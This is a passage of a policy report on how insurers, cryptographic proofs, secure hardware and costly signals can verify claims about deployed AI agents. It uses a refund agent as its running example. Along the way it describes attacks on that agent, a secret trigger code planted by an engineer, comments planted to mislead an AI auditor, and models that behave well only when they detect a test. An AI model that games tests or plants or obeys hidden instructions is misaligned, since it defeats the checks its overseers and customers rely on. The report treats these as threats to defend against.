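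Alma Cohen's 2005 study of an Israeli insurer found that customers who chose more cover had more accidents, but only if they had been driving for at least three years. New drivers may not know how good they are. Results can also differ within a country. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, found a positive correlation between cover and accidents in another French dataset.

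The signs of hidden information are clearer in annuities, which pay an income until the buyer dies, so the buyers who live longest cost the insurer most. In *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004), Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba found that British buyers who chose payments that rose over time lived longer than other buyers. Those who chose a guarantee that payments would continue for some years after an early death died sooner. Buyers apparently used what they knew about their own health to choose an annuity. Moral hazard is an unlikely explanation, since few people live longer because of the type of annuity they own.

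In their review *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2009), Cohen and Siegelman concluded that the correlation between risk and insurance coverage exists in some markets but not others, and can differ between groups of customers in the same market. They advise policymakers to look for evidence from the market in question instead of relying on the general theory. That advice applies to AI, where policymakers might otherwise assume that the most dangerous companies will be the most eager to buy insurance.

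Careful people sometimes buy more insurance, which economists call propitious selection. Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry's *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006) describes an example in American insurance for nursing-home care. People who expected to need a nursing home were more likely to buy a policy and more likely to end up in a home. But cautious people, such as those who kept up with preventive health checks, were also more likely to buy a policy and less likely to need the care. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so policyholders as a whole were no more likely than others to enter a nursing home, and a simple comparison of cover and claims would have missed the hidden information.

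A refund company that buys a large policy could likewise be expecting trouble, or it could be cautious about everything. Insurers will need years of claims to find out which is more common.

### What cyber insurers ask and what they check

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for AI. In both cases, much of the risk lies in software and working habits that an insurer cannot easily see. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined the application forms that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Insurers asked what sensitive data a company held, how it protected the data and whether it had suffered earlier incidents, but they asked little about how its technology fitted together.

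Later forms often included a question about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services. The company had signed a statement that it used multi-factor authentication and then claimed for a ransomware attack, in which hackers lock a victim's data and demand payment. Travelers said it had found that the company used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not its servers. The two sides soon agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed, so no court ruled on the allegation.

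A signed answer on an application form is therefore a stronger attestation than the same claim on a website, because a company that lies may have no cover when it needs it. But Travelers discovered the problem only after an attack, and an insurer may never check a false answer if the customer makes no claim. Cancellation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the refund company had lied on its form, a retailer relying on its insurance might have no one to collect from.

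Claims data show insurers which security questions are worth asking. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers with their incidents. Companies that hardened their systems, such as by applying secure settings to every server, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication reduced the likelihood by a factor of only 1.4, and only for companies that used it for all remote logins, administrator accounts and critical data. An insurer therefore learns very little by asking only whether a company uses it.

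Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems from outside, reported in 2024 that customers with one type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to file a claim. The device may not have caused all those claims, since a company that leaves it exposed may be careless in other ways. An insurer can use the finding to set prices regardless of the cause, but a certifier has to be more careful, because requiring companies to replace the device would not help much if general carelessness were the problem.

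Britain has comparable figures for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme that requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who has access, and defences against malicious software. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. The "Plus" version adds technical tests. The government says that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

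Part of this difference may exist because careful organizations are more likely to get certified. That matters to a government that wants to know whether the five controls work, but much less to a buyer who only wants to identify careful suppliers. But if certified organizations are also smaller and less attractive to hackers, the figure would mislead the buyer too.

Insurers could learn more by inspecting clients, but competition discourages them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients press cyber insurers to keep checks light, and many insurers still use questionnaires for fear of upsetting customers. Most premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often pays the same as before. Some lawyers supplied by insurers prefer not to record which safeguards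 were in place during an incident, because a plaintiff could use the record in court, so insurers lose evidence about which safeguards work.

An insurer can also save money by not inspecting applicants. If an inspection costs $3,000 and one applicant in ten is a bad risk who will cost an extra $20,000 in claims, inspecting everyone saves an average of only $2,000 in claims per applicant. The insurer does better to accept the bad risks and charge everyone a little more.

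Trout, who now works at AIUC, is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), which points out that cyber insurers have started to scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) also credits cyber insurance with encouraging better security. The two sides may be describing different stages of the same market. An outside scan is cheap and doesn't bother the customer, so competition is less of an obstacle to scanning than to sending an engineer.

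The AI equivalent of a scan would be to attack the refund agent through an ordinary customer account. Insurers will need such new checks because the old ones may not work for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to underwriters, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

### Insurers back away from AI

Most business insurance policies used to contain no terms about AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the hacking losses that insurers covered unintentionally 20 years ago. Insurers then excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold cyber insurance separately, and they seem to be doing the same with AI.

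In January 2026 ISO, a company that writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy if they arise from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The other two remove coverage for only some of these losses.

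More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. One insurer's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions they file for. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

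The refund company's general liability policy would probably not have paid for mistaken refunds anyway, because they don't injure anyone or damage property. The company would need professional liability insurance to cover them, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading there too. A retailer who hears only that the company "has insurance" should therefore ask to see the policy's wording.

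An exclusion that an insurer applies to every customer provides no information about any one of them, but it does suggest that the insurer can't price the risk. The insurer Mosaic said other insurers were excluding AI because they saw it as too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Some specialists have started selling the missing cover. CSIS describes most of the policies below, and AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the one from HSB, a division of the German reinsurer Munich Re.

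| Policy | When it pays |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI's measured performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | The AI performs badly, makes things up or breaks regulations |
| AIUC | An AI agent fails |
| Testudo | Someone sues the customer over its generative AI |
| HSB, for small businesses | AI contributes to an injury, property damage or a harm such as copyright infringement in advertising |

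These policies differ in what their prices could reveal. Munich Re has to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, which is close to what a buyer wants to know. Testudo has to estimate how often its customers will face lawsuits, so a harmful system whose victims never sue would look like a good risk.

The price and availability of AIUC's insurance depend on the results of an audit for the AIUC-1 certificate, Insurance Journal reported in July 2025. The audit's simulated attacks also help insurers price risks that have little or no claims history, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to trick an AI agent that issues refunds, and each success costs $300. If 1% of simulated attacks succeed, the insurer can expect to pay $3,000 a year, and if 5% succeed, $15,000. The tests measure only the success rate, so the insurer still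 has to guess how many people will try and how much they will take.

A retailer would learn more from a vendor's premium than from the fact that the vendor is insured, because an insurer may accept a bad risk at a high price. If two similar vendors buy $1 million of cover from the same insurer on the same terms, and one pays $10,000 and the other $60,000, the insurer apparently thinks the second is much riskier. A vendor rarely has a reason to show customers a high premium, but the retailer can ask to see it.

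An insurance seller's incentives also depend on whose money is at risk. Armilla is a managing general agent, which sells policies on behalf of insurers that bear the losses. An agent that earned only a commission would have much the same reason to be lenient as a credit-rating agency. The insurers can reduce that incentive by tying the agent's pay to later claims.

### Could insurers replace hired auditors?

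AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) proposes that governments require AI developers to buy liability insurance instead of relying on verifiers that developers choose and pay. Developers would pay their insurers too, but an insurer would have its own capital at stake.

Compulsory insurance could do the most good with companies that can't afford the harm they might cause. A $500,000 loss would bankrupt a start-up with an unsafe refund agent and only $100,000 in assets. But the start-up can't lose more than it has, so on the earlier assumptions it treats the risk as a cost of $15,000 a year and won't pay $50,000 for full cover. If the law required full cover, the start-up would have to pay the $50,000 or make its agent safer. Reducing the chance of failure to 2% would cut the fair premium to $10,000 and save it $40,000 a year.

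The incentive works only if the insurer can tell that the agent has improved. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests tying premiums to safety standards and certification. That would help if the certificates were accurate, but the insurer would then be relying on the auditors it was supposed to replace.

Insurers have little data, which makes it hard for them to judge risk for themselves. If a safeguard halved a 2% yearly claim rate, an insurer would need about 2,300 customers with the safeguard and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. By then, many of those customers would be using a different AI model. The size of losses is just as uncertain. CSIS notes that AI systems' false statements and other failures have cost companies anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright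 settlement.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without a claims history, and that AI is unusually cheap to test. Nuclear insurers had little data in the 1970s, yet they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. The example shows that insurers can make good guesses when their own money is at stake. But nuclear insurers could study a reactor's design and inspect a plant that changed slowly, whereas nobody has a settled way to test whether an AI system might escape human control.

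Trout also argues that crude prices would do some good, because a developer that used AI on a larger scale would pay more. This might slow the industry down, but if two developers of the same size paid the same premium, neither would gain by being safer than the other, and the public couldn't tell from their insurance which one was safer.

Correlated losses are a separate problem, which better data wouldn't solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. On average, it pays $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the companies use the same model and fail together, it has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is the same, but to survive a bad year the insurer would need 50 times the $20 million that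 is almost always enough when failures are independent.

Some harms would exceed any insurer's capital. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025. Suppose a developer had a much larger policy, with a $1 billion limit, and each year faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The insurer would expect to pay $1 million a year, while the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The developer might still buy the safeguard because the disaster could destroy the company, but it would have that reason even without insurance.

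Several proposals would raise more money to cover AI disasters. Trout (2024) suggested a compulsory government insurance scheme that charges developers according to their risk, but acknowledged that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose their money if a disaster occurred. These investors would have more capital than insurers but would know no more about what happens inside a laboratory.

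A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, might detect risks that an ordinary insurer would miss. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if each frontier company were partly liable for its rivals' disasters, the companies would have a reason to monitor one another and might form mutuals. A competitor's engineers could spot unsafe practices, but they could also learn trade secrets, and a handful of companies that inspect one another might prefer to be lenient. The mutual could reduce both problems by employing its own inspectors and reporting only their conclusions to members.

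A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would have to prevent them from insuring themselves. Many large companies own a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this option. If a captive satisfied the law, no outsider would need to examine the developer or put money at risk.

Even a well-funded outside insurer cares only about harm its client would have to pay for. Under current American law, developers are mostly liable only if they neglect established precautions that would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. AI has few established precautions, so an insurer might reasonably expect to pay little even for an unsafe system. Contracts reduce the developer's liability further. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in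 the previous 12 months. If the refund company had paid $60,000 in that time and a fault in the model cost it $2 million, it could usually recover no more than $60,000. The refund company's insurer would bear most of the loss, even though it has no access to the model.

The proposal therefore suits frequent, moderate losses such as mistaken refunds, where an insurer soon learns whether it misjudged the risk. Compulsory insurance might also provide some compensation to victims of larger disasters. But insurance would be a poor substitute for deep access to a frontier laboratory, since an insurer could collect premiums for decades before anyone learned whether it had judged the risk correctly.

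### When inspection makes a certificate redundant

An insurer that inspects the firms it insures may change what other people need from a certificate. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models professional firms that use AI, such as radiology practices, rather than the laboratories that build it. A firm promises to pay its clients if the AI makes a provable mistake that the firm's staff fail to catch. Firms with skilled, attentive staff expect to pay less often, so the promise can serve as a certificate of their care.

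Suppose a careful firm has a 2% chance of having to pay each year, a careless one has a 10% chance, and the two kinds are equally common. Each has $1 million of its own to pledge, or it can pledge $10 million by insuring 90% of it. Leaving out the insurer's fees, the expected yearly costs are:

| Promise | Careful firm | Careless firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, uninsured | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
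| $10 million, insurer does not inspect | $560,000 | $640,000 | $80,000 |
| $10 million, insurer learns which firms are careful | $200,000 | $1 million | $800,000 |

An insurer that doesn't inspect charges both firms the same premium, $540,000. The larger promise then costs a careless firm only $80,000 more than a careful one, the same difference as with the small promise, even though it looks more impressive. With an inspection, the difference is ten times as large, which makes the promise much harder for a careless firm to imitate. In this model, insurance makes a certificate better at separating careful firms from careless ones only to the extent that the insurer inspects them.

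Clients may also learn what the insurer found, for example because a firm has to disclose its insurance terms when it bids for work. A firm's promise then adds less, because clients already know something about which firms are careful. In Bauer's illustration, if 35% of the insurer's information reaches clients, the certificate is useful for the largest share of jobs when an inspection has an 82% chance of revealing whether a firm is careful. If 95% reaches them, the certificate is most widely useful when that chance is about 16%, and any better inspection makes it useful for a smaller share of jobs. These percentages come from invented inputs, so only the general pattern matters.

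A client loses nothing when a certificate becomes redundant in this way, because the insurer's findings have replaced it. But somebody has to pay for the inspection. In the example, an insurer that doesn't inspect collects $540,000 from a careful firm and expects to pay out only $180,000. If only careful firms make the promise, inspecting would cost the insurer money and end this profit. Bauer finds that an insurer acting alone would never inspect. In a more competitive market, a rival could inspect, identify the careful firms and offer them a lower price. However, Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance suggests that competition can also discourage inspection.

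Bauer recommends a standard for disclosing how thoroughly an insurer inspects, so that firms could pay for a better inspection and show clients that they had. The refund company's policy might state that the insurer attacks the agent through ordinary customer accounts every month. A retailer would still need to see the policy's limit, because an insurer that can lose only $100,000 has less reason to test carefully than one that can lose $10 million.

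## What can technical proofs show about a deployed model?

An insurer that attacks the refund agent through an ordinary customer account learns how the agent behaves that week, but not whether it is the same agent that an assessor certified in March. The deployer can say it is, but would also gain from swapping the certified agent for another. Several technical methods let outsiders check narrow claims about a model without taking the deployer's word.

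| Method | What it can prove | What outsiders must trust | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A model is identical to the one the deployer committed to | That the commitment covers everything relevant | The weights, and which model customers get |
| Secure hardware | A certain program ran on a certain model and gave a certain result | The chip's maker and the security of the chip | The weights and the test questions |
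| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives a certain output for a certain input | The mathematics and the checking software | The weights |
| Statistical test | The live service's answers look like the named model's | That the service doesn't recognize the test | Small or rare substitutions |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered an entry since outsiders recorded its fingerprint | Those outsiders, and whoever wrote the entry | Anything that nobody entered |

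### A fingerprint of the model

A deployer can commit to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. To make the fingerprint, the deployer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. If the deployer publishes the string in March, an assessor who receives the weights in July can recompute it and see whether the weights have changed. Outsiders who have only the string can't work out the weights from it.

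Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so a fingerprint can't show how much a model has changed. A version that the deployer compressed slightly to save money fails to match, just as an entirely different model would.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects behaviour. For the refund agent, that includes its instructions, its tools and the software that pays out money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a commitment that covers a model's weights, its number formats, any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. The refund company usually couldn't make such a commitment alone, because it rents its model from a laboratory and never sees the weights. The laboratory would have to commit to the model, and the refund company to everything else.

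Computing a plain fingerprint takes little longer than reading the model's file, but a commitment that supports mathematical proofs about the model takes more time to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters (weights) for models of up to 13 billion, so the largest took about half an hour. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take around 15 hours, which is practical for a laboratory that releases a new model every few months.

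### Secret tests in secure hardware

Unlike a commitment, secure hardware can show that someone tested the model. Some processors can set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip measures the software in it and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. Outsiders can check the signature to see which software is running. This process is called remote attestation.

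Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to let an assessor and a deployer test a model without trusting each other. The assessor first agrees the test program and questions with a regulator. The deployer then sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the assessor sends the test, also encrypted. The enclave runs the test and releases only a total score and a signed statement linking it to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The assessor never sees the weights, and the deployer can't prepare the model for the questions because it never sees them.

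Releasing only a total score also limits how much information a malicious test program could leak. A score out of 5,000 can carry about 12 bits, while the weights in the researchers' prototype take up about 32 billion bits.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the difference arose because the enclave had no GPU. Even without an enclave, the same compressed model on an ordinary processor cost $2.61 for the same number of tokens.

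The compressed model also got only 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. An enclave can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two are equally safe. If customers use the uncompressed model, the assessor should test that one.

Newer hardware removes most of these problems because it extends the sealed area to GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model with and without the protection. The protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, although badly configured software could slow it by 30% to 40%. Both work for a company called Confidential.ai, but other measurements are similar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that a busy service on an older NVIDIA chip lost less than 3%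 of its output.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its price. Outsiders have to trust the manufacturer's keys and hope that nobody has broken into the chip. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to extract secrets by observing a chip's timing or power use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers. This makes results harder to forge, but it also gives attackers more chips from which to steal secrets. If each of two chips independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of being able to forge both results and an almost 10% chance of being able to steal the weights from at least one chip.

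Few customers can yet use this protection with the best-known models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's service for running its Gemini models did not offer it, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a service that did. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft sells such a service and that Anthropic has published a technical approach. Since the hardware reduces speed so little, the main obstacle is probably that customers and regulators haven't demanded the protection.

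### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers used in it, which for AI are usually the model's weights. The proof does not depend on a chip's manufacturer.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a deployer says that A times B equals C, where each grid has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. An assessor can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and check whether

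A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only 75 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost never match, provided the deployer had to commit to C before it learned r. Modern proof systems extend this idea to a whole model, and the assessor needs only a commitment to the weights. The deployer does much more work than it would to run the model normally, but the assessor can check the result cheaply.

These systems have improved quickly. An earlier one, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can handle a model with 400 billion. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built a rival system in the same month and compared the two:

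| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including the random choice of words | By default, one token |

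Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. Song gives a figure of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. That overhead is too high for replying to every customer email but acceptable for a certification test. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving the answers to 5,000 test questions of that length would cost about $320 and take a little over five days on one GPU.

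However, Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. Quarterly runs of 5,000 tests, with one proof per test, would therefore expose a secret model's weights within a year. Sable suits models whose weights are already public, while FlashProve could be used for secret ones.

Sable and FlashProve both prove facts about a slightly different model from the one a deployer would normally run. GPUs round numbers in ways that depend on the software and on how many requests they handle at once, so the same model can give different answers to the same input. Both systems replace this arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that gives the same result every time. Sable's whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, and it scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on a general-knowledge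 test. The proofs describe the live service only if the deployer also gives customers the whole-number version.

Song proposes a system that leaves the live model's arithmetic unchanged and checks a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. By default, it is designed to catch replies in which at least half of the computation is bad. Such a reply passes one random check at most half the time, so its chance of passing all 105 checks is at most 2<sup>−105</sup>. Even a deployer that made 2<sup>64</sup> attempts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting such a reply through. The system makes three sets of 105 checks to cover different parts of the work.

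But a deployer could do almost half of the computation wrongly in every reply and still pass. Catching replies in which only 10% of the computation is wrong would take 2,073 checks instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. The system is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

### Checking the live service from outside

Hardware attestation and mathematical proofs need the deployer's cooperation. Statistical tests usually don't, so an assessor can use them on a service that offers neither. But they provide much weaker evidence, especially if the deployer has substituted a model similar to the original. Earlier researchers had trained programs to recognize a model's writing, and these told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that programs trained this way did no better than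 chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself.

Assessors can't rely on running their own copy of the model and looking for identical answers. The paper found that commercial services' answers never exactly matched those of the researchers' copies, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are more informative, but the assessor needs the original model for comparison and a service that provides these probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely words at each step, and Anthropic provided none.

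The test in *API-TAIL* uses the assessor's copy to score ordinary text. When 5% of requests went to a model from an unrelated family, the test detected this 54% to 96% of the time with 200 requests. When a service added its own hidden instructions, the test flagged it in 79% of checks with short answers and 99% with longer ones. That would help with the refund agent, whose instructions matter as much as its model. But services with heavily compressed models almost always passed when the answers were short.

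At the test's highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, weekly checks would wrongly flag an honest provider three or four times a year. After a failed check, an assessor should therefore demand stronger evidence, such as a hardware attestation, before withdrawing a certificate.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognize the test. If it knows the assessor's questions, it can send those to the certified model and everything else to a cheaper one. Here too, the assessor therefore needs new questions and an account the provider doesn't recognize.

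### Logs that show tampering

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its records detectable. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the previous one. If the refund company later edits entry 40, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. The company could recompute every later entry to hide the edit, so outsiders need to keep copies of recent fingerprints. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) explains that investigators use such logs to reconstruct attacks. Intruders therefore have a reason to alter them too.

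Web browsers already use a public system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. AI versions are less mature. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) reports building a log of AI systems' decisions but acknowledges that the log has no outside witnesses, so a customer would still have to trust the company that keeps it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar log that records every update to a model's training. An assessor could use it to check whether a company had changed its model since the last visit.

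A log can't show that its entries are true or that nothing is missing. DeepDelver's employer could have recorded its invented security policies in a perfect log. If an employee reverses forty duplicate refunds without recording them, the log will be intact but won't include the near misses. Logs are more reliable when software makes the entries automatically, before anyone knows whether the results are good.

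### One complete chain

Suppose the refund company wants a certificate that uses all of these methods. In March, the laboratory that supplies its model publishes a fingerprint of the weights. The refund company publishes another that covers the agent's instructions, its tools and the software that pays refunds. An outside organization records both in a public log. This step fails if a fingerprint leaves something out. For example, if the company keeps the agent's refund limit in a separate database, it could raise the limit from $100 to $10,000 without changing its fingerprint.

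The assessor then writes 5,000 new attacks and sends them, encrypted, to an enclave that contains the agent, the model and a simulated shop. The model has to be inside because the attestation wouldn't cover a model running elsewhere. The test is compromised if someone has broken into the chip or if an employee of the assessor leaks the attacks.

The company could also repeat the test until the agent passed, so the enclave should log each run before it starts. If it logged only the results, a company that controlled the machine might be able to discard a bad result before anyone saw it.

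The chip signs the score together with the fingerprints of the agent and the test. A genuine signature shows only that a genuine chip ran some program. Someone independent has to read the test program, confirm that it counts bad refunds correctly, and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the signed statement. If nobody does this, the company could get a valid signature for a program that gives every agent full marks.

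In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the live service also runs in an enclave, which checks the model against the certified fingerprint and signs every reply. The retailer's software could reject any reply without a valid signature. If the live service can't run in an enclave, the assessor could demand mathematical proofs for a random sample of replies. If the company sent 5% of its conversations to an uncertified model, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one reply from that model. At Solberg's price, 100 proofs would cost $6.40.

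The company must not know which replies the assessor will choose, so it should have to commit to its record of each conversation before the assessor draws the sample. Otherwise, it could use the certified model only for the conversations it expects the assessor to choose. Statistical tests through ordinary accounts would provide a further check because they don't rely on the company's records.

### What deep access adds

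Even an assessor that is certain which agent it is testing can miss a problem that ordinary questions never trigger. Suppose a dishonest engineer has instructed the agent to refund anyone who types a secret 12-letter code. There are about 95 quadrillion possible codes, so testers making 1,000 guesses a second would need around three million years to try them all. An assessor that could read the agent's instructions might find the code in a minute. If the engineer had instead trained the model to recognize the code, the instructions would not reveal it, and the assessor would need the training records.

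Companies have good reasons not to hand over such material. Brundage and colleagues suggested having an AI system summarize it, but this works only if the assessor can trust the AI. *Agentic Witnessing* proposes a way to establish that trust by running an AI auditor in an enclave. The company loads its private files, the auditor answers questions about them, and the hardware attests to which software produced the answers. The assessor receives a signed transcript and never sees the files.

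The company might hide instructions in the files to mislead the AI auditor, such as a comment telling it to report that everything is safe. The design fixes a fingerprint of the files before questioning begins, so the company would have to plant these instructions without knowing how the audit would go. The instructions would also appear in the signed transcript, where a later investigator could find them. The company could still leave out its most damaging files. To discover that, the assessor would need another source, such as a staff interview or a log of every file.

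An assessor can also check a secret process by sampling it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies sampling to training as well as to a model's answers, because testing a finished model can't show whether the company trained it as promised. The company commits to a record of every training step, and the assessor then chooses some steps to check. If the company falsified 1% of 10,000 steps, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. If it falsified only one step, the chance would be 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a company that skips a lot of work to save money, but unlikely to catch an engineer who makes one small, malicious change.

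### Perfect proof of a poor test

These methods can prove only that something happened to a particular system, not that a test measures safety. *AI Identity* notes that an enclave "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". If the 5,000 attacks include no impostors, an agent that pays every impostor can still be certified with a flawless chain of proofs.

Better proofs also don't help when a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. There is no agreed test for whether a model would escape human control, so a frontier laboratory does not yet have a result on that risk worth proving.

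These limits are serious, but much of the misrepresentation researchers have documented was simpler. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena, for example, was an experimental chat version, not the model it released. Meta said so in its announcement, but people who looked only at the ranking could easily miss it. If the site had required a fingerprint of the entry, anyone could have checked it against the published weights on the first day. Fingerprints would also have let the researchers who studied New York's hiring audits check whether the software had changed between 2023 and 2024, which they couldn't determine from the reports.

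The chain also makes cheating harder. Without it, a company can send the assessor a safer model, delete a failed run or keep using an old certificate after an update, all with almost no effort. To cheat when the chain is in place, the company has to break into a chip, corrupt the assessor or build an agent that resists attacks its engineers have never seen. The last option may be the easiest, and it would make the agent safer.

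A cryptographic seal could still mislead buyers, as the TRUSTe seal did, if they took it as proof of general safety. A certificate reading "refused 4,997 of 5,000 attempts at refund fraud, first run, March version" would be harder to misread than one reading "cryptographically verified".

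## Which commitments are too costly for an unsafe deployer to copy?

A deployer can also back its claims by putting something of its own at risk. The refund company could promise to repay any money its agent gives to impostors, or offer a reward to anyone who tricks the agent. As with a certificate, such a commitment informs buyers only if it would be too expensive for an unsafe firm to copy.

### Four kinds of costly signal

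*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost. It is mainly about governments trying to judge one another's intentions, but includes a case study of companies releasing language models.

| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example | When it costs an unsafe firm more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model before release | If outsiders notice a breach and punish it |
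| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building a test facility | Rarely, since the facility costs every firm the same |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Letting outside assessors work inside the company | If each visit might uncover a problem |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can earn some back | Making an AI system's decisions easier to inspect | If only careful firms use what they have built |

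Suppose the refund company spends $300,000 making its agent's decisions easy to trace. If it is careful, it reads the records and prevents $250,000 of losses, so its net cost is $50,000. If it is careless, it never reads them and bears the full $300,000 cost. If buyers' trust is worth $100,000 to the company, it will do the work only if it is careful.

OpenAI took on an instalment cost in November 2026, when it began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Each month of this access is riskier for a company with more to hide. But the programme is a pilot, and a company could let a pilot lapse without breaking a promise.

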